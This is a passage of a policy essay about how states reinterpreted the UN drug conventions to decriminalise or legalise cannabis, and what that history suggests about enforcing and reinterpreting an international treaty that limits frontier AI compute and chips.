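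In 2001, Portugal stopped treating possession of up to ten days' supply of any drug as a crime. Police still confiscate the drugs and send the person to a panel that can impose a fine or suggest treatment. Portugal's legal case is much stronger than the Dutch one because Portuguese law still forbids both possession and sale. Collins points out in *A Brief History of Cannabis and the Drug Conventions* that the UN's official commentary on the 1961 convention leaves the punishment of possession for personal use "to the discretion of each Party". The 1988 convention is stricter, but its exception for constitutional principles and basic legal concepts leaves room for such a law.

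The INCB was hostile to Portugal for years, according to *The INCB Report for 2022, Regulated Cannabis Markets and International Legal Tensions* (2023), a critique by IDPC and the Global Drug Policy Observatory (GDPO) at Swansea University. The Deep Dive reports that the board now cites Portugal as the leading example of how to soften cannabis laws within the treaties. Collins writes that few people still question whether decriminalisation is lawful. In this case, national practice and a sound reading of the text clarified what the treaties allow.

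### The American claim of flexibility

In November 2012, voters in Colorado and Washington State approved licensed cannabis shops. The federal government had spent much of the previous century persuading other countries to ban drugs. It kept its ban on cannabis, but in 2013 it told prosecutors to leave state-licensed businesses alone if the states regulated them strictly.

William Brownfield, the State Department's senior drugs official, defended this at the UN on 9 October 2014, asking how he could "be intolerant of a government that permits any experimentation with legalization of marijuana" (quoted in IDPC's *US State Department official calls for 'flexibility' on drug control treaties*, 2014). His policy was that governments should respect the existing treaties, interpret them flexibly, tolerate one another's drug policies, and keep fighting criminal organisations. GDPO's *Fatal attraction*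 concluded that the United States faced "a treaty breach it does not wish to admit" while trying to protect the system as a whole.

The Obama administration based its legal case on flexibility and prosecutorial discretion, according to *Marijuana Legalization is an Opportunity to Modernize International Drug Treaties* (Walsh and Bennett, 2014). The discretion argument resembles the Dutch one but has to justify much more. American prosecutors were ignoring an entire industry that state governments licensed and taxed, with sales of $25 billion in 2021 by the INCB's count.

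American officials could also say that the federal government still banned cannabis and could not order the states to do the same. The INCB replies that a treaty binds a country's whole territory, including its states and provinces. The treaty's text supports the INCB's position, since the exception for constitutional limits covers the duty to punish but not Article 4.

That leaves "flexible interpretation", but later practice can settle a treaty's meaning only if the parties share an understanding of it, and here they don't. According to Collins, Russia, China and Egypt are certain that the treaties allow no such flexibility. A 2014 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, *Has the US just called for unilateral interpretation of multilateral obligations*, argued that the State Department had stretched the boundaries of interpretation.

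### Uruguay and Canada

In December 2013, Uruguay became the first country to legalise cannabis nationwide. Registered residents may grow it at home, join a club or buy up to 40 grams a month from a pharmacy. The government avoids saying that it broke the treaty. According to Bewley-Taylor's *Politics and Finite Flexibilities*, the government argues that human rights obligations take precedence where they conflict with drug control, and that a regulated market serves the drug treaties' own aim of protecting people's health and welfare.

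The health argument is a weak interpretation of the treaty. Lawyers read a treaty's words in light of its purpose, but the drafters also chose how to achieve that purpose, by limiting drugs to medical and scientific use. If a party could abandon that limit whenever it thought another approach would work better, Article 4 would bind no one.

Human rights law gives Uruguay more support, though mostly for private conduct. South Africa's constitutional court ruled in 2018 that the right to privacy protects adults who grow and use cannabis in private. A duty to license pharmacies is much harder to derive from that right. The legal scholars Piet Hein van Kempen and Masha Fedorova argue that a state may have to permit a regulated supply if, and only if, this protects rights such as life and health better than prohibition does. On their argument, the legal question depends on disputed evidence about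 health.

The INCB replies that the drug treaties are the more specific law and therefore determine how human rights apply to drugs. *The INCB Report for 2022, Regulated Cannabis Markets and International Legal Tensions* objects that the right to health entered treaty law only after the 1961 drug convention, so that convention can hardly set the right's limits. The objection seems right, but it doesn't establish that Uruguay's market was legal.

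Canada legalised the commercial sale of cannabis in October 2018. The INCB had warned that the bill was incompatible with Article 4(c), and the foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, acknowledged to the Senate that the law meant "contravening certain obligations relating to cannabis" under the drug conventions, adding that "we need to be open about that". Canada offered to work with other parties on a solution. It remains a party, and its obligations have not changed.

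The INCB also argued, in Canada's case, that the duty to limit drugs to medicine and science had become a peremptory norm, a rule like the ban on genocide from which no state may depart. That is implausible, because a reservation cannot override a peremptory norm, and five years earlier the UN had accepted a Bolivian reservation that allowed a non-medical use of coca.

Because Canada admitted that its law violated the treaty, lawyers cannot cite that law as evidence that Canada reads Article 4 as allowing cannabis shops. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test of whether states still call a violation a violation, Canada did less damage to the treaty than the United States, although both allowed large commercial markets. The admission also made it harder for diplomats to pretend that nothing was wrong, which Bewley-Taylor thinks they could do only while the United States and Uruguay were the sole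 offenders.

### Home growing and clubs in Europe

Four EU countries have legalised cannabis without allowing shops. The table takes its dates from EUDA and its limits from *Educate not Lie #1* (2026) by ENCOD, a European network that campaigns for drug law reform.

| Country | New law | Home growing | Non-profit clubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | December 2021 | 4 plants per household | Yes |
| Luxembourg | July 2023 | 4 plants per household | No |
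| Germany | February 2024 | 3 plants per adult | Yes |
| Czechia | January 2026 | 3 plants per adult over 21 | No |

The text of the 1988 convention offers a reasonable defence of home growing. It covers growing for personal consumption in the same clause as possession, so the same exception applies to both. When Germany joined, it declared that the basic concepts of its legal system "may be subject to change". A government can therefore argue that its legal system no longer treats growing a few plants at home as a criminal matter.

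Germany's clubs are harder to defend because each may grow cannabis for up to 500 members and hand it out to them, which is distribution in any ordinary sense. The clubs make no profit, but Article 4(c) does not distinguish between commercial and non-commercial supply.

Germany and Luxembourg had planned to go further. Germany's governing coalition wanted licensed shops, and Luxembourg wanted a state-controlled supply chain. But EU law requires member states to make it a crime to grow or supply controlled drugs "without right", and the European Commission indicated that it would consider proceedings against a country that opened a market. The EU's court can impose fines, which neither the INCB nor the CND can do. IDPC's review concludes that these rules slowed or ended the plans in both countries. Germany's Green Party had also conceded in its 2018 bill for licensed shops, as quoted by TNI,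 that such shops were "not compatible with the international prohibition regime at this stage".

The compromise has made it easier to possess cannabis than to obtain it legally. An early German evaluation found that clubs met less than 0.1% of demand in 2024.

### Bolivia leaves and returns

Bolivia's conflict with the 1961 convention was narrower. Its new constitution protected coca as part of the country's heritage, but the treaty required an end to coca chewing. In 2009 the government proposed amending the treaty to remove that requirement. Eighteen countries objected, which was enough to block the amendment, according to WOLA, the Washington human rights group where Walsh works.

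A state may normally make a reservation only when it joins a treaty. Bolivia therefore gave notice in June 2011 that it was withdrawing, and in the last days of that year it applied to rejoin with a reservation on coca (Metaal 2012, *Bolivia the coca leaf and the right to reserve*). It ceased to be a party on 1 January 2012. Under Article 50, the reservation would stand unless a third of the parties objected within 12 months.

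The UN circulated Bolivia's request to rejoin the drug convention on 10 January 2012. By the deadline a year later, 15 states had objected, and blocking the request would have taken objections from 61 of the 183 parties, according to UNODC's *Bolivia to re-accede to UN drug convention* (2013). (WOLA counts 184 parties and a threshold of 62.) Bolivia's accession took effect on 10 February 2013. Its reservation, printed in the United Nations' *Bolivia (Plurinational State of): Accession* (2013), allows people in Bolivia to chew coca, drink it as tea, use it as medicine, and grow and trade as much leaf as those uses require. Bolivia promised to keep controlling coca crops to prevent cocaine production.

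WOLA reports that the United States organised the opposition to Bolivia and brought in all the other members of the G8. Voters in Colorado and Washington State had legalised cannabis two months before the deadline for objections. The objectors also included Portugal and the Netherlands, which had themselves needed some latitude under the treaties. Canada, which objected even though Bolivia was using a lawful procedure, broke the same convention five years later without using any procedure.

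Any party that has legalised cannabis could in principle do what Bolivia did and leave the convention, then rejoin with a reservation. It would lose its rights under the convention while it was outside, and it might not get the reservation. Coca chewing is a local tradition that hardly affects anyone outside the Andes, whereas cannabis is the world's most widely used illegal drug. In 2020, 25 of the CND's 53 members voted against a far milder change to the treatment of cannabis. If a third of all parties objected to the reservation, the country would have to stay outside the convention or rejoin without the reservation.

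### The 2020 vote and American rescheduling

That milder change came from the WHO, whose experts issued six recommendations on cannabis in early 2019. Governments argued about them for nearly two years. On 2 December 2020 the CND adopted only one, the removal of cannabis from Schedule IV, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention.

The vote acknowledged that cannabis has medical uses. It did not legalise recreational sale anywhere, because Article 4 still applied. The encyclopedia article *Cannabis and international law* reports that some analysts expected little or no legal effect, while others thought the change would make medical cannabis easier to obtain.

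Hungary had voted against the EU's agreed position. At a CND meeting in December 2026, its new government disavowed its predecessor's votes against two of the recommendations, according to Drug War Chronicle's *UN Drug Policy Meetings Bring Reform Signals* (2026). The result still stands, but a new vote on cannabis might be less close.

In the United States, the argument has moved to the federal government's own drug schedules, which are separate from the UN's. On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved two kinds of cannabis from Schedule I, the strictest, to Schedule III: medicines that the US drug regulator has approved, and cannabis that businesses handle under a state medical licence. Forty states issue such licences, according to Mondaq's *Cannabis Rescheduling Arrives, With Limits* (2026). Medical cannabis companies can now deduct ordinary business expenses from their taxes.

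The US government used the 1961 convention to make this change. American law lets the attorney general reschedule a drug to carry out treaty obligations, and the department used that power to skip the usual public consultation. The order left recreational cannabis in Schedule I, which National Law Review's *Marijuana* (2026) links to the duty to limit the drug to medical and scientific purposes. American states run the world's largest recreational market, but the federal government still treats the convention as a reason to keep that market illegal under federal law.

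A separate proposal would move all cannabis to Schedule III. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) held 11 days of hearings on it in the summer and had filed its final brief by 9 November (Angell 2026, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*). Even if the proposal succeeds, state-licensed recreational shops will not become legal under federal law, because Schedule III is for prescription medicines. Medical cannabis businesses are already struggling with the new federal rules. Jackson (2026) complains in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended* that these rules make sense for a pharmaceutical drug but not for cannabis.

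### Does the convention already allow legal sale?

Kenzi Riboulet-Zemouli, a researcher who favours legalisation, thinks governments have overlooked an exemption. *High compliance, a lex lata legalization for the non-medical cannabis industry* (2022) notes that Article 4(c) applies "subject to the provisions of this Convention", words people tend to omit when quoting it. One of those provisions, Article 2(9), releases parties from applying the convention to drugs "commonly used in industry for other than medical or scientific purposes".

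On this reading, recreational cannabis is an industry with a purpose other than medicine or science, so a government that wants to legalise it need only take effective measures against harm and report to the INCB each year how much cannabis the industry handles. Riboulet-Zemouli adds that the drafters left the exemption open so that governments could use it in circumstances the drafters could not foresee.

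The exemption in Article 2(9) does not cover recreational cannabis, because it requires a government to ensure that "the harmful substances cannot in practice be recovered" from the drug. It was meant for industrial processes that use a drug up or make it useless as a drug, and the only example anyone gave during the negotiations was morphine in photography. People buy recreational cannabis to take in its intoxicating ingredient, so no shop could meet the condition and still sell them what they want. Riboulet-Zemouli is right that Article 4(c) has exceptions and that the drafters were thinking of the future. But Article 2(9) covers every drug in the convention, so the same argument would let a government open cocaine shops.

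TNI rejects the argument as "legally indefensible", and *Highly Non-Compliant*, a lawyer's article on JD Supra, also calls the argument's premise incorrect. TNI's opinion carries extra weight because TNI supports legalisation and would benefit from a reading that made legalisation lawful.

Other reformers have tried to call a regulated market a scientific experiment. The convention does not define "scientific", so a trial with a research plan, a limited number of participants and an end date might qualify. Colorado's shops clearly do not qualify, because they sell to any adult and have no end date.

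Collins makes a more modest case for flexibility. He argues that the 1961 convention was mainly a system for regulating trade, that its drafters left most outright bans to national judgement, and that its cannabis rules are a rough copy of those for opium. He concludes that the treaties need not obstruct national reforms. This history supports the Portuguese law and probably home growing. But Article 4(c) still covers "distribution of" and "trade in" drugs, and a government that doesn't have to imprison cannabis sellers may still have a duty not to license them.

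The INCB therefore has the better reading of the conventions on the main question, although its supporting arguments are often poor. It says in its reports that licensed non-medical sales breach the conventions, while decriminalising possession within certain limits does not. Bewley-Taylor, who has criticised the board's reasoning elsewhere, calls its view of regulated markets "entirely valid".

### A separate agreement among the legalising states

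Bewley-Taylor would like those states to modify the convention among themselves, through the inter se procedure. They would agree on rules for a legal cannabis market and might trade with one another. They would still apply the convention to all other drugs and in their dealings with other parties. More states could join later. Unlike with Bolivia's method, other parties could not block the change by vote.

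The 1961 convention does not forbid such an agreement, but the Vienna Convention's general conditions are hard to meet. The agreement must not undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole, and the 1961 preamble describes a convention "limiting such drugs to medical and scientific use". Supporters can reasonably answer that the preamble puts health and welfare first and that removing one drug leaves the system for the rest intact, but this argument is not certain to be right.

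The agreement must also leave other parties' rights and duties unaffected, and the evidence on this point has become less favourable since 2020. EUDA reports that the quantity of herbal cannabis seized in 2024 rose by 278% in the Netherlands and more than tenfold in Belgium, where authorities intercepted large shipments from North America and elsewhere outside Europe. In November 2025 the agency issued its first Europe-wide drug alert, about strong and sometimes pesticide-contaminated North American cannabis. Some of this cannabis may come from illegal growers who would operate even without legalisation, but an agreement that expanded legal production would still need export controls that Canada and the American states have not provided.

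No group of states has yet announced an agreement of this kind. The governments most likely to join would first have to admit that they are breaching the drug treaties, and so far they have faced few consequences for the breach.

### What happened to the states and to the treaties

Russia, with support from Japan and China, pressed the INCB to start a procedure against Canada that can end in an embargo, according to Bewley-Taylor. The procedure begins confidentially, so outsiders cannot tell how far it went, but IDPC says no embargo has followed. Instead, in its reports for 2023 and 2024, the board warned several governments that were considering legal markets, including Germany, Czechia and Colombia.

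Uruguay suffered a more concrete penalty because of American law. In 2017 several pharmacies there stopped selling cannabis after banks, worried about American rules on drug money, threatened to close their accounts.

The board also argues that legalisation has failed to achieve its own aims. In 2023 it said that illegal sellers still supplied 40% of the market in Canada, nearly half in Uruguay and 75% in California (UN Information Service, 2023). Critics point out that illegal sellers once had the entire market, so those figures imply a large loss for them. According to IDPC, legal shops took 78% of Canadian spending on cannabis in 2022, up from 24% after the first year. Criminal charges against adults for cannabis offences fell by 85% between 2017 and 2020. More Canadians seem to use cannabis than before, although use was already rising and surveys before 2018 were patchy. A government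 that cares about arrests and illegal profits can therefore see good reason to continue, despite the INCB's criticism.

The treaty system's role as a forum has suffered more than its controls. Until 2024, the CND had always adopted its resolutions by consensus. It voted on two that year, and in 2025 members demanded a vote on every one. INCB (2026) attributes the loss of consensus to disagreements over subjects including non-medical cannabis and services that reduce the harm from drug use.

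Selling cannabis is still a crime in most countries. Of the more than 180 parties to the drug treaties, only Uruguay and Canada have legalised commercial or state-run sale nationwide. Thailand removed most controls in 2022 and thousands of shops opened, but in 2025 the government announced that it would restrict cannabis to medical use again.

Controls on other drugs have changed much less. In 2024 the INCB approved more than 3,800 government estimates and set 380 others, covering over 1,500 tons of narcotics for medical use (INCB, 2025). No party has opened commercial shops for heroin or cocaine. In March 2026 the EU restated its "strong support" for the INCB, even though four EU countries had legalised some cannabis growing.

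Several explanations fit these facts. Cannabis has about ten times as many users as cocaine, so many more voters had a personal interest in changing the law. Medical programmes had also made cannabis familiar, which both the INCB and reformers think prepared the public for legal sale. The legalising states still need the rest of the treaty system, because their hospitals import opioids under it and their police rely on foreign help against traffickers. Because the convention controls drugs one by one, a government can stop applying it to cannabis while still applying it to morphine.

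It is hard to say which reason mattered most, because cannabis is the only drug that several countries have legalised despite the treaties. There are signs that the treaties had limited influence. Oregon decriminalised possession of hard drugs, which the conventions allow, then reversed the policy in 2024 after public complaints. But it has also licensed centres where adults can take psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, without a prescription, and Colorado has decriminalised several psychedelics. Psilocybin is in the strictest schedule of the 1971 convention. Its supporters have presented it largely as a therapy, much as supporters of cannabis did 20 years earlier.

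### The expert panel

In resolution 68/6, the CND created an independent expert panel, which is due to present its final recommendations in 2027. The panel accepted written contributions until 15 November 2026, according to IDPC's *CND Expert Panel invites contributions to independent review of UN drug policy* (2026). In December the CND confirmed Rodrigo Uprimny Yepes, a Colombian jurist, to replace Milton Romani of Uruguay on the panel. Reformers welcomed the choice but worried that governments might not respect the panel's independence, and Colombia stressed that Uprimny does not represent the country.

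The panel's task is to strengthen how governments carry out the existing conventions. It could propose an inter se agreement, a review of how cannabis is scheduled or a clearer account of what "medical and scientific" means, but governments that oppose legalisation could object that these proposals go beyond its mandate. Its recommendations will not be binding, but the CND will have them for its next high-level review of drug policy, in 2029.

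## Is AI enough like drugs for the drug treaties to be a guide?

People who compare AI with drugs are mostly arguing about enforcement. Opponents of a global AI ban point to cocaine, which nearly every government has banned for decades and which traffickers now make more of than ever. They add that each crackdown raises the price and so attracts new suppliers. In their view, if governments cannot stop a trade that nearly all of them condemn, they have little chance of stopping one that many of them welcome.

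Defenders of AI controls use drugs as an example too. Plan A in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would have the United States and China delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, which some readers called a global panopticon. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can read. Alexander concedes that the rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14.

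Both comparisons accurately describe part of the drug control system, which has kept legally made narcotics from leaking across borders while illegal production has grown. They differ in whether they liken frontier AI to a legal Xanax factory or an illegal jungle laboratory. Neither covers cannabis, where the rule weakened because governments decided to license a drug they had promised to limit. An AI treaty could weaken in the same way even if it were easy to enforce.

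### The nuclear comparison

Researchers who study AI treaties have mostly looked to weapons treaties rather than drug treaties. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examined five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. They concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification. They also noted that the United States had rejected a verification plan for biological weapons partly to protect companies' secrets, and that AI companies would also want to protect theirs.

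*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some propose an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, treating chips like uranium, or deterring a race to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rivals' projects. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, that private companies develop it, and that it changes quickly. They add that software is hard to detect and that no shock like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger. Even the parallel between chips and uranium has limits, because chips give off no radiation and anyone can copy a trained model once its developer releases it.

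Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives people terms for thinking about rivalry, helps them anticipate what will fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. For example, the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy suggests that rivals will reject any AI treaty that seems designed to preserve one country's lead.

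This defence is reasonable, though it would justify studying almost any history. A failed policy can suggest a risk for AI, but judging how likely the same failure is requires knowing how similar the cases are. On several of the critics' points, drugs are closer to AI than warheads are. Private producers make drugs, millions of people want them, and governments disagree about how dangerous some of them are. Still, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering found no perfect match, and drugs are not a perfect match either.

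### How drugs and AI differ

| Feature | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Many farmers and small laboratories, easily replaced | A few companies, which depend on a few chip suppliers |
| Legitimate demand | Large for opioid medicines, small for cocaine | Very large for existing models, disputed for superintelligence |
| Hiding production | Easy | Hard for large training runs, easier for small ones |
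| What the rule controls | A molecule, which stays the same | Often compute, which buys more ability each year |
| Harm from one breach | Mostly to users and the places where gangs operate | Possibly to everyone |
| Powerful states | The United States led; Russia and China support strict control | The United States opposes global limits; China has backed no particular one |

The demand for drugs is a poor guide to the demand for banned AI. Most proposed limits would let people keep the models they already use, whereas the drug treaties leave recreational cocaine users with no legal supply. The customers for a banned system would be companies and governments seeking an advantage over their rivals. There are far fewer of them than cocaine users, but they have much more money, and a government that wants the system can protect the people who build it.

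The difference in harm matters most for how good enforcement has to be. If police and customs officers stopped 98% of the world's fentanyl, deaths would fall steeply. But if each organisation able to build a superintelligence had a 2% chance per year of evading a ban, independently of the others, the chance of at least one succeeding in a given year would be about 18% with ten such organisations and about 87% with 100. If one success is enough for a catastrophe, a ban that is 98% effective works only while very few organisations are able to build a superintelligence.

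This argument applies to superintelligence more than to lesser dangers. If a treaty banned models that are good at cyberattacks, each breach would do some harm, as with drugs, so a ban that prevented only some breaches might still be worth having.

One discouraging difference is that drug controls have had a powerful state behind them, while nobody of comparable influence is pressing for a limit on AI. The United States spent decades pressing other countries to adopt drug controls, and it is still tightening its own. An executive order of December 2025 classed illicit fentanyl and the main chemicals used to make it as weapons of mass destruction, according to the Indian Central Bureau of Narcotics' *Trade advisory* (2026).

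### Precursors and chips

The drug rules that most resemble proposals for AI are those that control ingredients. Makers of synthetic drugs need precursors, many of which also have legal uses, much as AI developers need chips that also serve other customers. Article 12 of the 1988 convention obliges governments to monitor the manufacture of and trade in the chemicals on two lists, which together had 51 entries by the end of 2024. A government can ask to be told before anyone ships the more strictly controlled chemicals to its territory. The exporting government must then say who is sending what to whom, how much, and when and where it should arrive. The importing government can check whether the buyer exists and has a use for the chemical, and can ask for the shipment to be stopped.

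Since 2006 governments have exchanged these notices through an INCB website called PEN Online. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) counts about 500,000 notices since then and reports that recipients viewed 85% of them. In 2025 the system monitored more than 34,000 planned shipments, according to Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment* (2026).

In March 2025, authorities used the notices to stop one of those shipments, three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a chemical that traffickers use to make fentanyl. The INCB estimates that it could have become 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl, or 700 million to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) notes that the chemical had come under international control only three months earlier. The INCB had been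 publishing information about it since 2021, so the listing took about three years. This is good evidence that the notices can work, but the traffickers probably had other suppliers, and nobody knows how much of the chemical got through before 2025.

Several proposals would apply similar controls to AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls for a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced chips and suggests registering each one under a unique number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would add checks on buyers, like those banks make on new customers, and records of everyone who has held each chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a controlled facility. It concludes that this is technically sufficient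 to keep new chips out of secret projects, largely because the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates an essential packaging step.

In some ways chips should be easier to control than chemicals. Chips can be numbered individually, unlike the 32,000 tons and 5 billion litres of precursors that the notices covered in 2024. A precursor is also used up in making the drug, but a chip stays in a building and draws electricity, so an inspector can come back and count it. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require new chips to report their location securely in order to function. But a smuggled chip can train models for years, while a smuggled drum of chemicals makes one batch.

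Another difference, less obvious but probably more important, is that importing governments want to stop the diversion of drug chemicals, which is why export notices work. Mexico, for example, does not want its gangs to have fentanyl precursors. In November 2025, after a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, China began to require licences for exports of 13 such chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico (South China Morning Post, 2025). American chip controls, by contrast, are meant to keep chips from China, whose government wants its companies to have them, so notifying Beijing would not have stopped the smuggling of servers.

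A treaty binding the United States and China would require China to stop illegal imports, but a Chinese government that was itself breaking the treaty would approve the shipments. To detect this, the United States would need either its own inspectors or chips that report to both countries. The system for controlling drug precursors offers no precedent, because it only has to catch criminals.

### Smuggling, substitutes and efficiency

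Chip smuggling already resembles the diversion of chemicals used to make drugs. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of a California server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false paperwork about the buyers. *5G CATS* (2026) describes this and earlier cases and cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. Investigators reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

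How much this matters depends on the kind of limit. If half of the $300 million had gone to H100 chips at $40,000 each, the price Alexander gives, it would have bought 3,750 chips. Running at full speed in one place, they would reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft, in about three days and 10^26 FLOP in about ten months. Real training runs would take longer, because they never use chips at full speed. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A argues that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. That is plausible under Plan A, which would let the declared projects advance slowly. A fixed cap would hold them in place, so a smuggler would only have to exceed the cap to get ahead.

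Reporting is a weak point in the drug treaties and would be one in a chip registry too. Only 81 of the 191 parties to the 1988 convention had sent the INCB annual precursor data for 2023 by the deadline, and 26 had sent nothing for ten years or more, according to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025). A registry would need data from far fewer countries at first, but smugglers would route chips through the ones that kept poor records.

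Substitutes weaken chemical controls much more than they would weaken chip controls. When governments list a precursor, traffickers commission a close chemical relative that has no legal use and is easy to turn into the listed one. In the year to November 2024, governments reported more than 500 precursor incidents to the INCB involving 147 chemicals, of which only 18 were under international control. The Government of Canada reports that the number and range of fentanyl precursors seen by Canadian laboratories have grown rapidly since 2020.

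A chip that matches Nvidia's best is far harder to produce than a new molecule. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. People who want to avoid the controls can still buy weaker chips, and the California indictment includes gaming cards as well as data centre chips. But linking many weak chips is inefficient. Alexander reports that the largest successful training run spread across different places reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

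Efficiency gains undermine chip controls much more than precursor controls. Each molecule of fentanyl uses up one molecule of its precursor, so three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone can never yield more than about five tons of the drug. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls have therefore failed to hold China back, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which spent far less than its American rivals to produce a highly competitive model.

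Chatham House's criticism applies to controls one country imposes on another. A treaty could lower its compute cap as methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing so whenever tests show that a model has matched earlier performance with less compute.

### Would a ban need a police state?

A lower cap means more people to watch, and critics of a long AI pause fear this would lead to tyranny. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes two of them from 2023. Nora Belrose feared that the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state or eventually fail. They worried that research would move to countries with looser rules and that better methods would one day let someone build a dangerous system on a personal computer.

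*Muddling Along* replies that societies have stopped or stalled technologies without any such apparatus. Ordinary safety regulation made new American nuclear power plants uneconomical for decades, and opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most research on cooling the planet artificially. Leading work in a field usually happens in a few places that are hard to recreate elsewhere. The essay also predicts that AI methods would improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talented people would leave the field.

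Most of these examples are technologies that few people were desperate to have, so they are weaker evidence about AI, which companies and armies badly want. The argument about the industry's structure is stronger. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that their owners could declare. Alexander points out that there are fewer AI chip factories than Xanax factories, and larger companies own them. Inspecting a few hundred big industrial sites is routine work for a government. Governments used no-knock raids, street searches and sniffer dogs in the drug war because they were trying to control a product that millions of people sell and carry.

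Alexander concedes that Plan A has drawbacks. It would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If factories made about twice as many phones and computers as they do now, governments might have to tax these devices or require designs that cannot train AI. Alexander also argues that people object selectively, since hardly anyone noticed when the Trump administration introduced checks on chip buyers and their customers in January 2026.

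Both sides could be right at different times, depending on how many organisations can afford a dangerous training run. Alexander says the newest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train and that computing gets about 30% cheaper each year. If the compute needed for a given ability also falls threefold a year, the cost of training a model with that ability falls by a factor of about 4.3 each year. After five years, a $100 million model would cost about $70,000 to train, which thousands of universities, small companies and criminal groups could pay.

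The calculation assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate under a treaty that tries to slow them. It also concerns models as capable as today's, and the danger may begin at a much higher level. But if models at the dangerous level ever became that cheap, enforcing the treaty would start to resemble policing the cocaine trade, and a government that took the danger seriously would be tempted to be even harsher. MIRI's agreement already goes partway toward this, with its limit of 16 chips and interviews with researchers.

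Governments can delay that point by limiting the number of chip owners. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting small buyers' purchases and offering them remote access to large data centres instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tax incentives for small owners who move their chips into such centres. Drug enforcers never had that option, since drug crops grow in remote hills and a few people can make fentanyl in an ordinary building.

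Cocaine control is a poor guide to enforcing an AI limit now, but it becomes a better one as training gets cheaper. It is already a better guide for open-weight models that developers have released, since nobody can recall them.

### Rereading the rule

Governments could reinterpret a limit on AI, as some did with the rule on cannabis, even if the limit were easy to enforce. The small number of AI companies would make enforcement easier but could make this problem worse, because large firms that bring their country wealth and military strength have better access to ministers than cannabis growers had.

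American chip controls, which are national rules rather than treaty obligations, show how quickly a government can change its mind about AI hardware. The Biden administration wrote a broad rule on which countries could buy advanced chips. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025, then relaxed controls on some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, while imposing a 25% tariff on them. Congress meanwhile considered stricter controls. If a treaty had banned sales of "dangerous" chips to certain buyers, the administration could have announced that the H200 was not dangerous.

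A government that resents a treaty's terms has a further reason to read them loosely. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A avoids the hardest question between the United States and China, their relative power. The plan would give Chinese companies time and access to catch up, which Washington is unlikely to accept, but Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. If either government signed anyway, under pressure or after an accident, it would probably look for loopholes later.

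Other governments would have more reason to object to a generous reading of an AI treaty than they did to legal cannabis. Canada's shops did little harm to Japan or Russia, so protests had almost no consequences for Canada. A superintelligence built under a generous reading could threaten every other party, and a rival might respond with sanctions or sabotage. This makes it riskier to reinterpret a treaty openly and gives a government reason to do it secretly, for instance by deciding in a classified military document that a project falls outside the limit. Legalizing cannabis required published laws and public shops, so the INCB always knew what it was objecting to.

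Relaxing drug controls is also easier to reverse than relaxing AI limits might be. The rule against non-medical cannabis held for about 50 years, and a government that regrets legalisation can reverse it, as Thailand is trying to do. An AI limit that lasted 50 years would be a great success. But if one party reinterpreted it after five years and built an uncontrollable system, restoring the old interpretation would not reverse that.

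The contrast between cannabis and cocaine suggests that a rule is vulnerable when many people in a country want what it forbids and doubt the harm, and when their government can set that rule aside while keeping the rest of the treaty. A ban on AI that helps people make biological weapons has almost none of these weaknesses, since hardly anyone would campaign for such help.

The drug treaties suggest that governments would be more likely to reinterpret a limit on AI's general ability than any other kind of limit. Companies would want to exceed it, customers would want the better models, and many officials already doubt the danger. The limit would also be set by a number or a phrase that each government had to apply to its own industry. The people who most fear superintelligence want this kind of limit above all.

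## Which treaty rules could stop states from reinterpreting an AI limit?

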